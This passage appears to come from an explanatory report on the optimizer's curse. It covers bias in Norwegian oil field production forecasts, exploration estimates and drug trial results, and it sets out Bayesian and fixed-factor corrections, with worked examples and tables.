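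Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, in *Production Forecasting* (2020), compared companies' forecasts at the time of the investment decision with what the fields then produced. Of the 56 fields they began with, approved between 1995 and 2017, 32 had usable forecast ranges for the first four years of production. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, extended the work to 71 fields, 66 of which had four years of production. Both teams shifted each forecast to start in the year production began, so that a late start would not count as a shortfall.

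| Production in the first four years | Well-calibrated forecasts | Bratvold and colleagues, 32 fields | Nesvold and Bratvold, 66 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low forecast | 10% | 59% | about 40% |
| Between low and high | 80% | 31% | about 50% |
| Above the high forecast | 10% | 10% | about 10% |
| Below the central forecast | about 50% | 84% | almost 70% |

In the smaller sample, about 30% of the fields produced less than half of what the company had forecast.

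Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from method. Bratvold and colleagues built each four-year range by adding up the variances of the annual forecasts, which assumes that errors in different years are independent. But a field with poor rock will produce less than forecast every year, so its errors are correlated. If four equal annual forecasts each have a standard deviation of 20%, the standard deviation of their total is 10% with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. The ranges in the first study were therefore likely too narrow, which would make the companies look more overconfident than they were. Nesvold and Bratvold mostly used the companies' own forecasts of cumulative production, which avoid this problem, and still found them far from well calibrated.

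Between the second and fifth years, the fields had produced about 80% of the mean forecast on average. By the tenth year, average production had caught up with the forecast. The tenth-year figure is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because companies had by then abandoned some of the disappointing fields and put more money into the good ones, and only 37 of the 71 fields had ten years of data. Oil delivered late is also worth less, so in a companion paper, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, Nesvold and Bratvold (2022) discounted each year's oil at 8.5%. By that measure, the fields fell 24% short of the forecast over their first four years, or 31% if late starts are included, so about three quarters of the early loss arose after production had begun.

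Norway does not seem to be unusual. In 2011 Nandurdikar and Wallace examined nearly 150 large projects around the world. According to *Production Forecasting Optimism*, these projects delivered 75% of their forecast production, while Nesvold and Bratvold give the study's figure as about 80% after four years. In the table of accepted prospects, selection alone produced a shortfall this large only when the company accepted about one candidate in ten.

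### Prospects and base rates

Companies' forecasts have been worse for exploration than for field development. Alarfaj cites a 2004 review by Rose, who reported that most companies' exploration departments delivered only about half of the new reserves they had promised. In the Norwegian part of the North Sea, they delivered 38%.

A prospect's value depends on the chance of finding oil and on the amount of oil if there is any, and errors in the two estimates multiply. Suppose a geologist gives a prospect a 30% chance of holding 100 million barrels, when an ideal study would have given it a 20% chance of holding 80 million. Her expected volume is 30 million barrels instead of 16 million, so two moderate errors have nearly doubled the estimate. A company that drills its highest-ranked prospects will pick many that were overestimated in this way.

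Explorers can use base rates to estimate the chance of success. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) reports that about 20% of wells testing a new type of prospect found oil or gas, and only about 10% found enough to be profitable. As companies learned about an area, the success rate generally rose and the finds got smaller. The success rate dropped again in very mature areas. Prospects with a direct sign of oil or gas in seismic data succeeded about twice as often as the others.

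People neglect the base rate when they judge a case by its own features and forget how often such cases succeed. Suppose 20% of the wells in a new area succeed, and a seismic sign appears at 50% of the successful wells and 30% of the dry holes. Out of 100 wells, the sign will appear at 10 successful wells and 24 dry holes, so a prospect that shows it has a 29% chance of success. An explorer who compares only the 50% and 30% rates might put the chance at 63%.

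Neglect of this kind would make forecasts too high wherever success is rare, but AAPG found that explorers somewhat underestimated the success rate of prospects with direct seismic signs of oil or gas. A company that cut every estimated chance of success by the same fraction would make its forecasts for those prospects less accurate.

### Correcting new forecasts from old ones

The usual proposal in petroleum engineering is to measure how wrong past forecasts were and adjust new ones accordingly. Ed Capen, one of the Arco employees who described the winner's curse, was doing this in 1976. He had asked petroleum engineers for ranges that would contain the right answer 90% of the time, but their ranges contained it about 32% of the time. Warning them in advance helped only slightly, so he adjusted the ranges himself.

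If a company's P10 to P90 ranges have contained only 40% of outcomes, they have in effect been P30 to P70 ranges. On a bell curve, the proper range is 2.4 times as wide, so a forecast of 80 to 120 becomes 51 to 149.

Nesvold and Bratvold corrected the central forecast as well as the range. Their simpler version works as follows:

1. For each past field, divide the oil it had produced by the end of a given year by the company's mean forecast for the same period.
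2. Average these ratios. For the fourth year the average is 0.79.
3. Find the multiple of the mean forecast that one field in ten failed to reach, and the multiple that one field in ten exceeded. For the fourth year these are 0.31 and 1.13.
4. Multiply a new field's mean forecast by the three factors to get a corrected mean, low and high forecast. Do the same for every other year, using that year's factors.

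If a company expects 10 million cubic metres of oil in the first four years, with a range of 8 to 12 million, the corrected forecast is 7.9 million, with a range of 3.1 to 11.3 million. The correction does not use the company's own range. In a second version, Nesvold and Bratvold multiplied the company's low and high forecasts by factors of their own, and the results were no better. The ranges companies produced with elaborate computer models of the rock added almost nothing to the central forecast.

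They tested the factors by cross-validation, setting aside a tenth of the fields at a time and correcting their forecasts with factors calculated from the rest. The average bias disappeared, and the ranges contained about the right share of outcomes. This was a fairly easy test, because the fields set aside came from the same years as the others. In a harder test, they calculated the factors from fields that started by 2013 and applied them to later ones. The ranges improved, but production still fell well below the corrected mean. Either companies had become more optimistic or they had begun to select fields differently.

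Like Smith and Winkler's method, this one adjusts a forecast using evidence from other projects. But a fixed factor cuts every forecast by the same percentage, while the Bayesian correction depends on how far an estimate lies from the prior mean. Suppose a company with unbiased analysts accepts the better half of the prospects described above. The accepted prospects will deliver 87% of their estimates on average, so the company will adopt a factor of 0.87.

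| Raw estimate ($ million) | Estimate × 0.87 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 100 |
| 134 | 117 | 117 |
| 200 | 174 | 150 |

The factor of 0.87 is right for the average accepted prospect, but it undervalues the ordinary ones and leaves estimates for the most spectacular ones much too high. The factor also becomes too high when the company becomes more selective. If the company accepted only the best tenth, its prospects would deliver 79% of their estimates, and the factor would remove only part of the overestimate.

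A fixed factor, though, has the advantage of removing the average shortfall whatever its cause. Smith and Winkler's formula would only partly remove a shortfall caused by optimism that affects every forecast.

Multiplying all production forecasts by the same factor can also change which project a company prefers, even though it doesn't change the projects' ranking by volume. Suppose one field has an expected revenue of $150 million and costs $100 million, and another has an expected revenue of $80 million and costs $40 million. The first has the higher NPV, at $50 million compared with $40 million. If both produce 20% less than forecast, the first field's NPV falls to $20 million and the second's to $24 million. The example ignores the timing of production, which would usually lower both NPVs further.

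Nesvold and Bratvold also built a forecast without using the company's production curve. They took the production histories of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, scaled them to the same length and total, and averaged them, giving more weight to fields similar in size to the new one. They stretched the average curve to fit the new field. For the low and high forecasts, they multiplied this curve by roughly 0.4 and 1.6. The result was much better than the operating companies' forecasts and only slightly worse than the corrected company forecasts.

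They describe it as a "zero-skill" forecast that costs nothing. This understates the company's contribution, because the curve supplies only the timing, while the total volume of oil comes from the company's estimate when it decided to invest. Since this combination worked well, the early shortfall seems to come mainly from expecting the oil too soon.

### Whether some forecasts deserve less trust

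The comparison of projects A and B showed that the Bayesian correction improves choices when its user can distinguish accurate estimates from noisy ones. An oil company would therefore benefit from knowing which kinds of field have the least accurate forecasts.

Nandurdikar and Wallace thought they had found two signs: how thoroughly the company had explored the field before investing, and the density of the oil. Nesvold and Bratvold were not convinced. The two relationships had p-values of 0.019 and 0.042, nobody had tested them on new data, and the study relied on project teams to explain their own failures afterwards.

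They ran their own test on the Norwegian fields, using 16 features, including size, water depth, the oil price, the complexity of the rock and the number of exploratory wells. They first compared each feature with production as a share of the forecast. Only the quality of the reservoir rock showed much of a relationship, with a p-value near 0.01. But if none of the 16 features mattered, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least one result that strong. The directorate also updates its descriptions of the rock as production goes on, so it may describe a field's rock as poor only after production has disappointed.

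They then used several machine-learning methods to predict which fields would fall short and which had poor forecasts in general. None did better than predicting the average for every field. A weak relationship could easily go undetected among 66 fields, so the features may still be relevant, but a company couldn't use them to set a separate σ for each field with any confidence.

A company also could not rely on its staff's opinion of their own forecasts. In Nandurdikar and Wallace's study, project teams rated 75% of their production forecasts as good or excellent, but production fell short of these forecasts by about as much as it fell short of those rated fair or poor.

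If all fields have the same σ and prior, the correction changes the forecasts but not their order. Judging by the Norwegian evidence, a petroleum company can expect the correction to give it more realistic budgets and fewer projects that lose money. It has less reason to expect a better ranking of fields, unless it can find measures of forecast accuracy that these studies lacked.

### Selection, overconfidence and incentives

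None of these look-backs establishes why the forecasts were too high. Bratvold and colleagues consider honest mistakes and deliberate exaggeration as possible causes. They reject bad luck, arguing that if luck and error were to blame, the forecast errors would average about zero.

That would be true if the companies had developed a random sample of their candidates, but the look-backs include only the fields they chose to develop. Smith and Winkler showed that errors can average zero over all the candidates without averaging zero over the chosen ones. The omission is surprising, since Bratvold had written about the curse with Begg twelve years earlier.

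Selection can also put many fields below their low forecasts. Suppose analysts know how large their errors are and give a correct range around each raw estimate, again with τ equal to σ. If the company accepts the best half of its candidates, 19% of the accepted projects will fall below their low forecasts. If it accepts the best tenth, 47% will, a larger share than Nesvold and Bratvold found.

But selection cannot account for the fields that did better than their high forecasts. If the forecast ranges were well calibrated, only about 1% of projects would exceed the high forecast when a company chose the best half of its candidates, and almost none would when it chose the best tenth. In Norway, about 10% did. The ranges must have been too narrow, so overconfidence was part of the problem, however much of the shortfall came from selection.

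Bratvold and colleagues also found that forecasts seemed to be more optimistic when the oil price had been low, and they suspected that teams had exaggerated production to get marginal projects approved. Selection would produce the same pattern. When the price is low, a field needs a higher production forecast to clear the company's threshold, so the fields that clear it will tend to have larger positive errors.

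The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. The price explained only 5% of the variation in the same year but 57% after a lag of three years, and both figures come from a smoothed curve, which makes neighbouring years look alike. Nesvold and Bratvold included the price two years before the investment decision among their 16 features, but it did not help to predict the shortfall.

McVay and Dossary (2014) studied the question by simulation. They described every bias with two numbers, one for the share of possible outcomes that an analyst overlooks and one for whether she overlooks the bad ones or the good ones. Suppose a project's value follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $30 million. An analyst who considers only the better half of the outcomes will value it at $124 million. One who considers only the middle half will get the mean right but put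 the standard deviation at about $11 million.

In simulations with moderate overconfidence and optimism, oil and gas portfolios delivered as much as 30 to 35% less than their estimated value. Alarfaj extended the model to underconfident analysts, whose ranges are too wide, and found that underconfidence did as much harm as overconfidence. He also found that reducing bias consistently added more value than reducing uncertainty by collecting information or building more detailed models.

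These simulations show that biases could be large enough to explain the record. They can't show how much of the record is due to selection, because the model has no optimizer's curse when the biases are zero. McVay and Dossary define an unbiased forecast as one whose stated probabilities match the outcomes over many similar forecasts. Such forecasts are posterior means in Smith and Winkler's sense, so choosing the highest of them causes no disappointment on average. If a company chose among an honest analyst's noisy raw estimates, the analyst would count as an optimist in this model.

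The abstract of *Reservoir Forecast Quality* attributes 30 to 40% of the optimism about reservoirs to sparse data and a roughly equal share to decision bias, based on several large reservoirs in the Middle East and the Permian Basin of the United States, along with synthetic cases. This breakdown doesn't show how much of the optimism comes from selection, because sparse data can contribute in two ways. Having only a few wells may make the rock look more uniform than it is, which would bias the forecast directly. Sparse data also make estimates noisier, which increases the optimism produced by selecting projects with high estimates.

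### What would tell the causes apart

A company that measures its errors from a look-back will get a distorted answer, because outcomes exist only for accepted projects. Take the prospects with a σ of $30 million again. If the company accepts the better half, the errors in the accepted estimates will average $17 million and have a standard deviation of about $25 million. An analyst who knew only this would wrongly conclude that her colleagues were biased by $17 million, and would underestimate the spread of their errors.

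Comparing shortfalls across estimates in the same records would help show why projects fall short. If analysts added the same amount to every estimate, projects with the highest estimates would fall short by no more than the rest. If noise and selection were the cause, the shortfall would grow with the estimate, because a line fitted to outcomes against estimates would have a slope of α, which is less than 1. If analysts exaggerated estimates to get projects approved, the largest shortfalls would probably be among projects that had only just cleared the approval threshold.

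A second estimate would separate selection from bias more directly. Suppose a company has a new team value its accepted projects without seeing the first estimates. The first estimates average 100, the second average 85, and the projects turn out to be worth 80. If the two teams share the same bias and their errors are otherwise independent, selection accounts for 15 of the 20-point shortfall and the shared bias accounts for 5. The company would know the effect of selection long before the fields finished producing.

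Outcomes of rejected projects would be better still. These are available when another company takes over a licence and develops a field that the first rejected. Some licences also oblige a company to drill a particular well, and an estimate made after the company accepts that obligation can't have influenced the decision to drill. The Norwegian studies contain no forecasts for rejected fields, so neither comparison is possible with them.

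### Assumptions that projects share

Oil projects depend on many of the same assumptions, most obviously the price of oil. An error in the price forecast will make a whole portfolio look too good or too bad, even if it hardly affects the ranking of similar projects.

A rise in the oil price can also hide bad production forecasts. If a field produces 20% less oil than expected but the price is 30% higher, its revenue is 4% above the forecast. Alarfaj cites Nandurdikar's argument that this happened in the years before the price collapse of 2014, when companies thought their projects had done well and didn't notice how much value they had lost. A look-back should therefore compare actual production with the forecast before it compares revenue.

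Companies can create a shared error by valuing projects one at a time. Oil & Gas Journal's *Improving upstream forecasts* gives the example of teams that assume drilling rigs will be available whenever they need them. The assumption may be reasonable for any single project, but if the company approves ten projects and can hire rigs for only six, the other four will start late. Reviewing the projects separately will not reveal this error.

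Neighbouring fields often share a geological interpretation too. Forecasting teams may now run a hundred or more computer models of one reservoir, varying the properties of the rock, and average the results. If all the models assume that oil can flow freely across a fault that is in fact sealed, the average will be wrong by about as much as each model. Running more models makes the average more precise but does not correct this shared error. This may partly explain why Bratvold and colleagues found no lasting improvement in Norwegian forecasts over 22 years, even though the annual number of papers on probabilistic forecasting grew more than sixfold in that time.

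Shared errors also reduce what a company can learn from a look-back. If the errors of any two fields have a correlation of r, then n fields measure the average error as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent fields would. With a correlation of 0.1, the 32 fields of the first Norwegian study are as informative as about eight independent ones, and the 71 fields of the second as about nine. Nobody has published the correlation for these fields, but they lie in one region and a handful of companies operate many of them, so the statistical intervals around the correction factors are probably too narrow.

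### What companies do instead

None of these works describes a company that enters a prior mean, a τ and a σ into Smith and Winkler's formula before choosing projects. The closest to an official position is a 2012 statement by staff at Statoil, the Norwegian company now called Equinor, which Bratvold and colleagues quote. The staff wrote that the company required a thorough uncertainty analysis before any investment decision and chose between projects on their mean values. Such a mean accounts for the uncertainties the analysts know about, but it is still a raw estimate unless they have also allowed for how earlier means compared with actual results.

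Equinor paid for Nesvold and Bratvold's research, so it has at least taken an interest in using the record of past forecasts to correct new ones. Nesvold and Bratvold don't report that the company has adopted their correction factors, and they expect most geoscientists and reservoir engineers to find the approach "deeply unsatisfactory".

Calibration may have better prospects in shale gas, where a company can drill hundreds of similar wells and see the first results within months. Norway, by comparison, approved only 85 offshore fields in 22 years. Alarfaj describes how Fondren and colleagues used a database of earlier forecasts in 2013 to correct new shale gas forecasts. In his own case study, production forecasts were best calibrated when he updated them often and corrected them with the latest measurements of bias. He also found that a few past forecasts were enough to detect a moderate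 or severe bias, though having more made the measurement more accurate.

The industry's advice to itself is mostly about better habits. *Risk management*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, blames optimism among oil companies and their contractors for unrealistic costs and schedules, and recommends comparing a project with others of its kind. Another JPT article warns that forecasts can also be too pessimistic, which leads a company to undervalue what it owns. Bratvold and colleagues propose that companies promote and reward people for unbiased forecasts.

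Independent review looks like the most established of these practices. In *Recommended practices in exploration assurance*, Bond, Citron and Weaver draw on 40 years of experience with estimates of prospects. They recommend assurance teams, independent of the geologists who propose a prospect, to check both its chance of success and its likely size. A reviewer who has seen several hundred prospects has a rough prior, and less to gain from any one prospect than the geologists who proposed it. If the same team reviews every prospect and is too generous, the error will tend to affect them all alike and do little damage to the ranking.

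Her adjustments don't come with a stated weight, however, so nobody can tell whether she has cut an estimate of $160 million too much or too little. An assurance team could fix this by recording every estimate before and after its review, including those for prospects the company turned down. The variance of the original estimates would give τ² + σ² for all the candidates, and the wells the company drilled would eventually give α.

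## Drug development forecasts and trial results

A drug company deciding whether to pay for a large trial has to estimate the drug's treatment effect and its commercial value. The treatment effect is how much better patients do on the drug than on a placebo or another treatment. The commercial value is the net present value (NPV) of the profits if regulators approve the drug, and multiplying it by the chance of success gives the expected NPV. A clinical trial measures the treatment effect and provides a standard error for it. Nobody can measure the commercial value until years after launch, so the Bayesian correction is much harder to apply to it.

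Drugs usually go through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in a modest number of patients, and Phase III checks that result in larger, more expensive trials. The most important selection is therefore the choice of which drugs advance from Phase II to Phase III.

### Summers's correction for commercial forecasts

Gary Summers, whose 2021 talk was discussed earlier, proposed a correction for commercial forecasts in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019). He has a commercial interest in the problem as president of Pipeline Physics, a small research centre and consultancy. He begins by noting that the estimated return on late-stage development at 12 large companies fell from 10% to 2% over eight years. The optimizer's curse could keep returns below forecasts every year, but it would explain the decline only if it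 had worsened, for example because forecasts became noisier.

Summers simulated thousands of drugs with unbiased forecasts. Most drugs earned little, a few earned a great deal, and forecast errors were larger for larger markets. Forecasts of blockbuster profits, which he defines as five times the average, were 100% too high on average. He also cites simulations in which the estimated values of drugs entering Phase III are 25% to 45% too high.

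He puts forecast errors late in development at 75% of a drug's value, a figure he takes from "Pharmaceutical forecasting: throwing darts?", a 2013 article by Cha, Rifai and Sarraf in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version* objected that the forecasts apparently came from Wall Street analysts, and asked for the companies' own projections instead. The objection is fair, because a company needs the error variance of its own forecasts. Its staff know more about the drug than outside analysts, but they may also be more optimistic about it.

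Calculating the shrinkage weight α requires both the 75% figure and a measure of how much true profits vary between drugs. If the standard deviation of true profits equalled their average, and each error had a standard deviation of 75% of the drug's true profit, α would be about 0.47.

Summers's correction averages each forecast with the mean of the drug's class, such as drugs for the same group of diseases:

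corrected NPV = ε × class average + (1 − ε) × forecast NPV.

He calls ε the noise and 1 − ε the signal, so 1 − ε plays the role of α. To estimate the signal, he divides the variance of past drugs' realised profits by the variance of their forecasts. Using academic models and industry data instead, he puts ε at 67% to 76% just after Phase II. This implies a signal of 24% to 33%, but his article gives it as 20% to 33%. The mismatch makes little practical difference. In a class that averages $200 million, a $1 billion forecast is corrected to $360 million with a signal of 20%, $392 million with 24% and $464 million with 33%.

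A bigger problem is that realised profits also vary through luck, which makes the ratio too high. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of $200 million and forecast errors have a standard deviation of $300 million. The correct weight is 4/13, or 0.31. If luck adds variation with a standard deviation of $200 million to realised profits, the ratio rises to 0.62. Summers mentions technical adjustments to the ratio that may correct for this, but does not describe them.

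### The validation step

Summers sensibly tells companies to test the method on old forecasts before using it. In this test, a company corrects the forecasts, recalculates the ratio of variances, and accepts the correction if the noise has fallen substantially and the ratio is still below 100%. However, a company using these criteria would reject the right correction.

Corrected forecasts vary less than true values because they leave out differences between drugs that the company couldn't foresee. If the original forecast V has variance τ² + σ², the corrected forecast m + α(V − m) has variance α²(τ² + σ²), which equals ατ². The ratio of the true values' variance, τ², to this variance is 1/α, which is above 100% because α is below one.

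The next table uses the same standard deviations of $200 million and $300 million and leaves out luck. Its last column gives the slope of a line fitted to outcomes against corrected forecasts.

| Weight on the forecast | Summers's ratio after correction | Slope of outcomes on corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no correction) | 31% | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 63% | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 0.31 (correct) | 325% | 1.00 |
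| 0.20 | 769% | 1.54 |

Summers's test favours a weight just above 0.55, the square root of α, which leaves about 35% of the overestimate in place. The slope of outcomes against corrected forecasts is a better check. With the correct weight, a drug whose corrected forecast is $100 million higher than another's earns $100 million more on average, so the slope is one. A slope below one means the company has shrunk its forecasts too little, and a slope above one means it has shrunk them too much. Luck unrelated to the forecasts doesn't bias the slope. The company should also check that corrected forecasts and outcomes have the same average, because an error that raised every forecast equally wouldn't change the slope. It should run both checks on drugs that it didn't use to set the weight.

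Summers estimates that forecast errors reduce the value of Phase III by more than 10%, partly because companies cancel good drugs. His correction could improve comparisons between classes and stop companies funding drugs that aren't worth their cost. But it wouldn't help them find the best drug in a class, because even a correct weight for each class doesn't change the ranking within it.

### Why promising trial results shrink

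Chuang-Stein and Kirby (2017), in *Quantitative Decisions in Drug Development*, simulate a drug that improves patients' scores by exactly 1 point. Each Phase II trial has 50 patients per group, which gives the estimated effect a standard error of 0.4. If the drug advances only when the estimate is above 0.8, the average estimate among successful trials is 1.20. Although the threshold is below the true effect, it raises the average because it removes only low estimates. A company that plans Phase III around a successful trial's estimate will therefore, on average, overestimate the drug's effect.

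Anifrolumab, a lupus treatment, is a real example of a drug with disappointing Phase III results. Qu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and adjusting for the selection bias from a proof-of-concept study*, report that 62.6% of patients on the drug responded in Phase II, compared with 40.2% on placebo, a difference of 22.4 percentage points. In the two Phase III trials, the differences were −4.2 and 18.2 points. The US Food and Drug Administration published *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* in 2017. Such a collection can show that results diverge, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

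Selection is only one possible reason for the drop. Phase III trials may enrol a wider range of patients or measure a different outcome. In cancer research, for example, Phase II trials often measure how long patients go before their disease gets worse, while Phase III trials measure how long they live. A drug may do well on the first measure without much affecting the second. Such differences can bias a forecast even if the company tests only one drug.

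In *Selection bias, investment decisions and treatment effect distributions*, Wiklund and Burman (2021) calculated how much selection alone would contribute. They used three priors, each with a mean effect of 1. In the first, half of the drugs do nothing and the rest have an average effect of 2. The second is an exponential distribution, in which small effects are the most common. The third is log-normal, so every drug works at least slightly. A drug advances if its Phase II result is statistically significant. The table gives the advancing drugs' average Phase II estimate, followed by their average true effect.

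| Patients per group | Half do nothing | Exponential | Log-normal | Share advancing, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.79 / 2.08 | 2.82 / 2.10 | 2.52 / 1.42 | 21% |
| 50 | 2.32 / 2.01 | 2.14 / 1.86 | 1.79 / 1.33 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.06 / 1.96 | 1.80 / 1.67 | 1.44 / 1.24 | 57% |
| 200 | 2.00 / 1.92 | 1.56 / 1.51 | 1.22 / 1.14 | 75% |

Under the log-normal prior, the estimates are on average 77% too high with 20 patients per group and 7% too high with 200. Small trials also stop many useful drugs from advancing. Every drug has some benefit under this prior, but only 21% advance from the smallest trials.

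Selection can be severe when researchers test many drugs at once. Wiklund and Burman imagine small trials of 200 existing drugs against COVID-19, where the death rate is 20% and 75% of the drugs have no effect on it. About nine useless drugs and nine effective ones would advance. An advancing drug that truly cut the death rate to 15% would appear, on average, to have cut it to 10%. If the drugs shared one control group, an unusually high death rate in that group could make many useless drugs advance together.

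### The shape of the prior

The shape of the prior also affects the correction. An exponential prior with mean m multiplies the usual bell curve for the estimate, exp[−(V − μ)²/2σ²], by exp(−μ/m). If we ignore the rule that effects can't be negative, completing the square gives

posterior mean = V − σ²/m.

This correction subtracts the same amount from every estimate with the same error variance. In Wiklund and Burman's example, it subtracts 0.9 with 20 patients per group and 0.09 with 200. The normal formula instead moves an estimate a fixed share of the way toward the prior mean.

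They also tested what happens when the analyst chooses a prior with the wrong shape. When the true effects followed the log-normal prior and the trials were small, either of the other priors removed much of the bias. In larger trials, the prior in which half the drugs do nothing sometimes made the forecast worse by cutting high estimates too much and raising some low ones. The exponential prior did reasonably well. All three priors had the correct mean, so an analyst who also got the mean wrong could do worse.

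Wiklund and Burman estimated approximate effects from the p-values and sample sizes of 1,077 industry-sponsored Phase II trials in the registry ClinicalTrials.gov to see which shape was realistic. The exponential and log-normal priors fitted better than the third. In most trials, the effect was smaller than the planners had apparently expected. But many registered trials did not report the necessary figures, and the p-values didn't show whether a drug had helped or harmed patients, so the shape of the prior near zero can't be determined from these data.

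### Priors from similar drugs

The correction by Qu and colleagues, who all worked at the drug company Eli Lilly, is the same as Smith and Winkler's for the normal case. Their prior was the distribution of true effects in a portfolio of similar drugs for the same disease. They estimated it with a hierarchical model, which allows for differences in precision between trials.

The prior for rheumatoid arthritis was estimated from 48 Phase II trials. The effect was the difference between drug and placebo in the percentage of patients who improved by a set amount. The prior had a mean of 24.4 percentage points and a τ of 14 points.

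Unlike the Norwegian oil data, clinical trials give a separate standard error, σ, for each option. Suppose one arthritis drug has a Phase II effect of 45 points with a standard error of 15, and another has an effect of 38 points with a standard error of 5. With this prior, their posterior means are about 34 and 36 points, so the second drug should rank higher, but a company that compared only the raw results would choose the first.

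Fourteen of the 48 trials had led to Phase III trials, which let the Lilly team compare Phase II and Phase III results for 24 doses of nine drugs. The effects ranged from 10 to 75 points in Phase II but only from 20 to 40 in Phase III. The corrected estimates were closer to the Phase III results than the raw ones were. In a second comparison, of five diabetes drugs, the correction brought four of the estimates closer to the later results.

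This is one of the more direct tests of the prescription, but it is small. Different doses of one drug are not independent evidence, and the prior included the Phase II results that the team then corrected. The prior did not include the Phase III results, so they were still a real check. The team recommends using failed trials as well as successful ones to set the prior, which is difficult when companies don't publish their failures. For a new type of drug, it suggests using the average effects of existing types as the reference class.

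They also advise writing down the prior before the Phase II results arrive, so that those results aren't counted twice. If Phase III will use different patients or measures, they would first predict the effect under the new conditions and then correct for selection.

### Assurance and discounts

Trial planners usually report power, which is the chance of a statistically significant result if the drug has a particular effect. A power of 90% is often mistaken for a 90% chance of success. Assurance is the power averaged over a prior for the drug's effect. Best (2015), in *Using prior elicitation and Bayesian thinking to help shape decision making*, a presentation about work at the drug company GSK, gives this example:

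| True effect | Experts' probability | Power at that effect | Contribution to assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 30% | 36% | 10.8 points |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 36 points |
| 3 | 10% | 99.8% | 10 points |

Each contribution is the power multiplied by the probability the experts assign to that effect. The assurance is the sum of the contributions, 57%. The planners could still report a power of 90% by assuming an effect of 2. A much larger trial could raise the assurance only to about 80%, because the experts think there is a 20% chance that the drug does nothing.

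For normal distributions, let b and u be the mean and standard deviation of the planners' beliefs about the effect after Phase II, and s the standard error they expect in Phase III. The formula, which Chuang-Stein and Kirby take from a 2005 paper by O'Hagan and colleagues, is then

assurance = Φ[(b − 1.96s)/√(s² + u²)],

with Φ as before.

Assurance allows for uncertainty about the effect, but it doesn't correct for selection unless b does. Qu and colleagues criticise the common practice of setting b equal to the raw Phase II result, or using a nearly flat prior, which does much the same. The choice of prior mattered in a cancer trial that Best describes. The trial measured the hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths or other bad events on the drug divided by the rate without it, so a ratio below 1 favours the drug. The Phase II ratio was 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.23. A nearly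 flat prior gave an assurance of 68% for the Phase III trial, which then found a ratio of 1.02.

A more sceptical prior would have changed the forecast a good deal. If such drugs had no effect on average, and their log hazard ratios had a standard deviation of 0.15, shrinkage would move the Phase II hazard ratio from 0.75 to about 0.93, and the assurance would fall to about 31%.

Kirby, Burke and colleagues (2012), in *Discounting phase 2 results when planning phase 3 clinical trials*, proposed a correction that needs no explicit prior. They multiplied the Phase II effect by a fraction, choosing one that made the estimated assurance match, on average, the assurance calculated from the true effect. Their simulations give the following fractions when the true Phase II effect is 0.3 standard deviations:

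| Patients per group in Phase II | Drug advances above 0.1 | Drug advances above 0.2 | Advances above 0.1, but true Phase III effect is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Smaller trials and stricter thresholds require larger discounts. The discount in the last column also has to allow for a weaker effect in the Phase III population, so it is needed even when the Phase II trial is large.

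An alternative is to subtract one standard error from the Phase II result, but this can stop too many drugs. With 50 patients per group and a threshold of 0.15, it reduced the share of trials that led to Phase III from about 75% to about 40%. Kirby and colleagues compared assurance with actual success rates for Pfizer projects completed between 1998 and 2009 and concluded that the evidence supported discounting Phase II results.

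These fractions depend on the true effect, which planners don't know. A planner who has a prior can instead use the posterior mean, and the discount then varies with the result. In a dental pain example from Chuang-Stein and Kirby, the prior gives a 20% chance of no effect and otherwise centres on 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A result of 5 points should be discounted by about 30% if the trial had 100 patients per group, and by about 22% if it had 200. Under a normal prior with the same centre but a standard deviation of 2, the discount for the smaller trial is only about 10%.

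### Experts' priors at GSK

GSK set up a formal process for collecting expert judgments when data were scarce or hard to apply to the next trial. The team collects the evidence in a dossier and trains the experts. A session takes three to six hours and needs at least two facilitators. In one case, six experts gave separate distributions for the effect of combining two approved drugs and then agreed on a joint one. Based on that joint distribution, the planned Phase III programme had an assurance of 56%.

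The process deals with optimism by having experts estimate first how large the effect would be if the drug worked, and then how likely it is to work at all. For a drug for a rare disease in which earlier trials had failed, they put the chance that it worked at 25% and expected it, if it did, to slow patients' decline by about 30%. The Phase II trial failed, and GSK dropped its plans for Phase III. A later calculation put the assurance of the Phase II trial at only 21%. One failure can't show that the prior was right, but the calculation could have led the team to plan an early check for signs of failure.

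A prior with two parts shrinks some results by a larger fraction than others. Suppose the effect of a working drug has a standard deviation of 10 points around that 30%, and the trial's standard error is 12 points. A result of 20% would have a posterior mean of about 12%, because the drug might well do nothing. For a result of 40%, the posterior mean would be about 34%, because a drug with no effect would rarely produce a result that high.

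By 2015 GSK had run 13 of these exercises. Best reports that the programme cut the size of one Phase III study by 25%, saving more than £15 million and eight months. This shows that the priors affected decisions, but not that they were accurate. To check this, GSK could compare the stated assurances with how often the trials succeeded. If trials with an assurance of about 60% succeeded only 40% of the time, the priors would still be too optimistic.

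### How far the industry has adopted the prescription

Drug companies seem to have reached the correction mainly through clinical statistics rather than Smith and Winkler's work. Summers cites their paper but writes that pharmaceutical executives don't know of the optimizer's curse. Qu and colleagues use the same formula without citing Smith and Winkler. Their references lead back to a 1956 paper on empirical Bayes methods by Herbert Robbins and a 2011 paper on selection bias by Bradley Efron.

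Trial statisticians also studied selection. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021), Hughes and Pocock proposed shrinking the results of trials that stop early, and Hwang proposed a shrinkage estimator for the best treatment in a trial with at least four treatments. Hwang's problem is close to Smith and Winkler's, with treatments in place of investments. Both proposals and the 2005 paper on assurance came out before *The Optimizer's Curse*.

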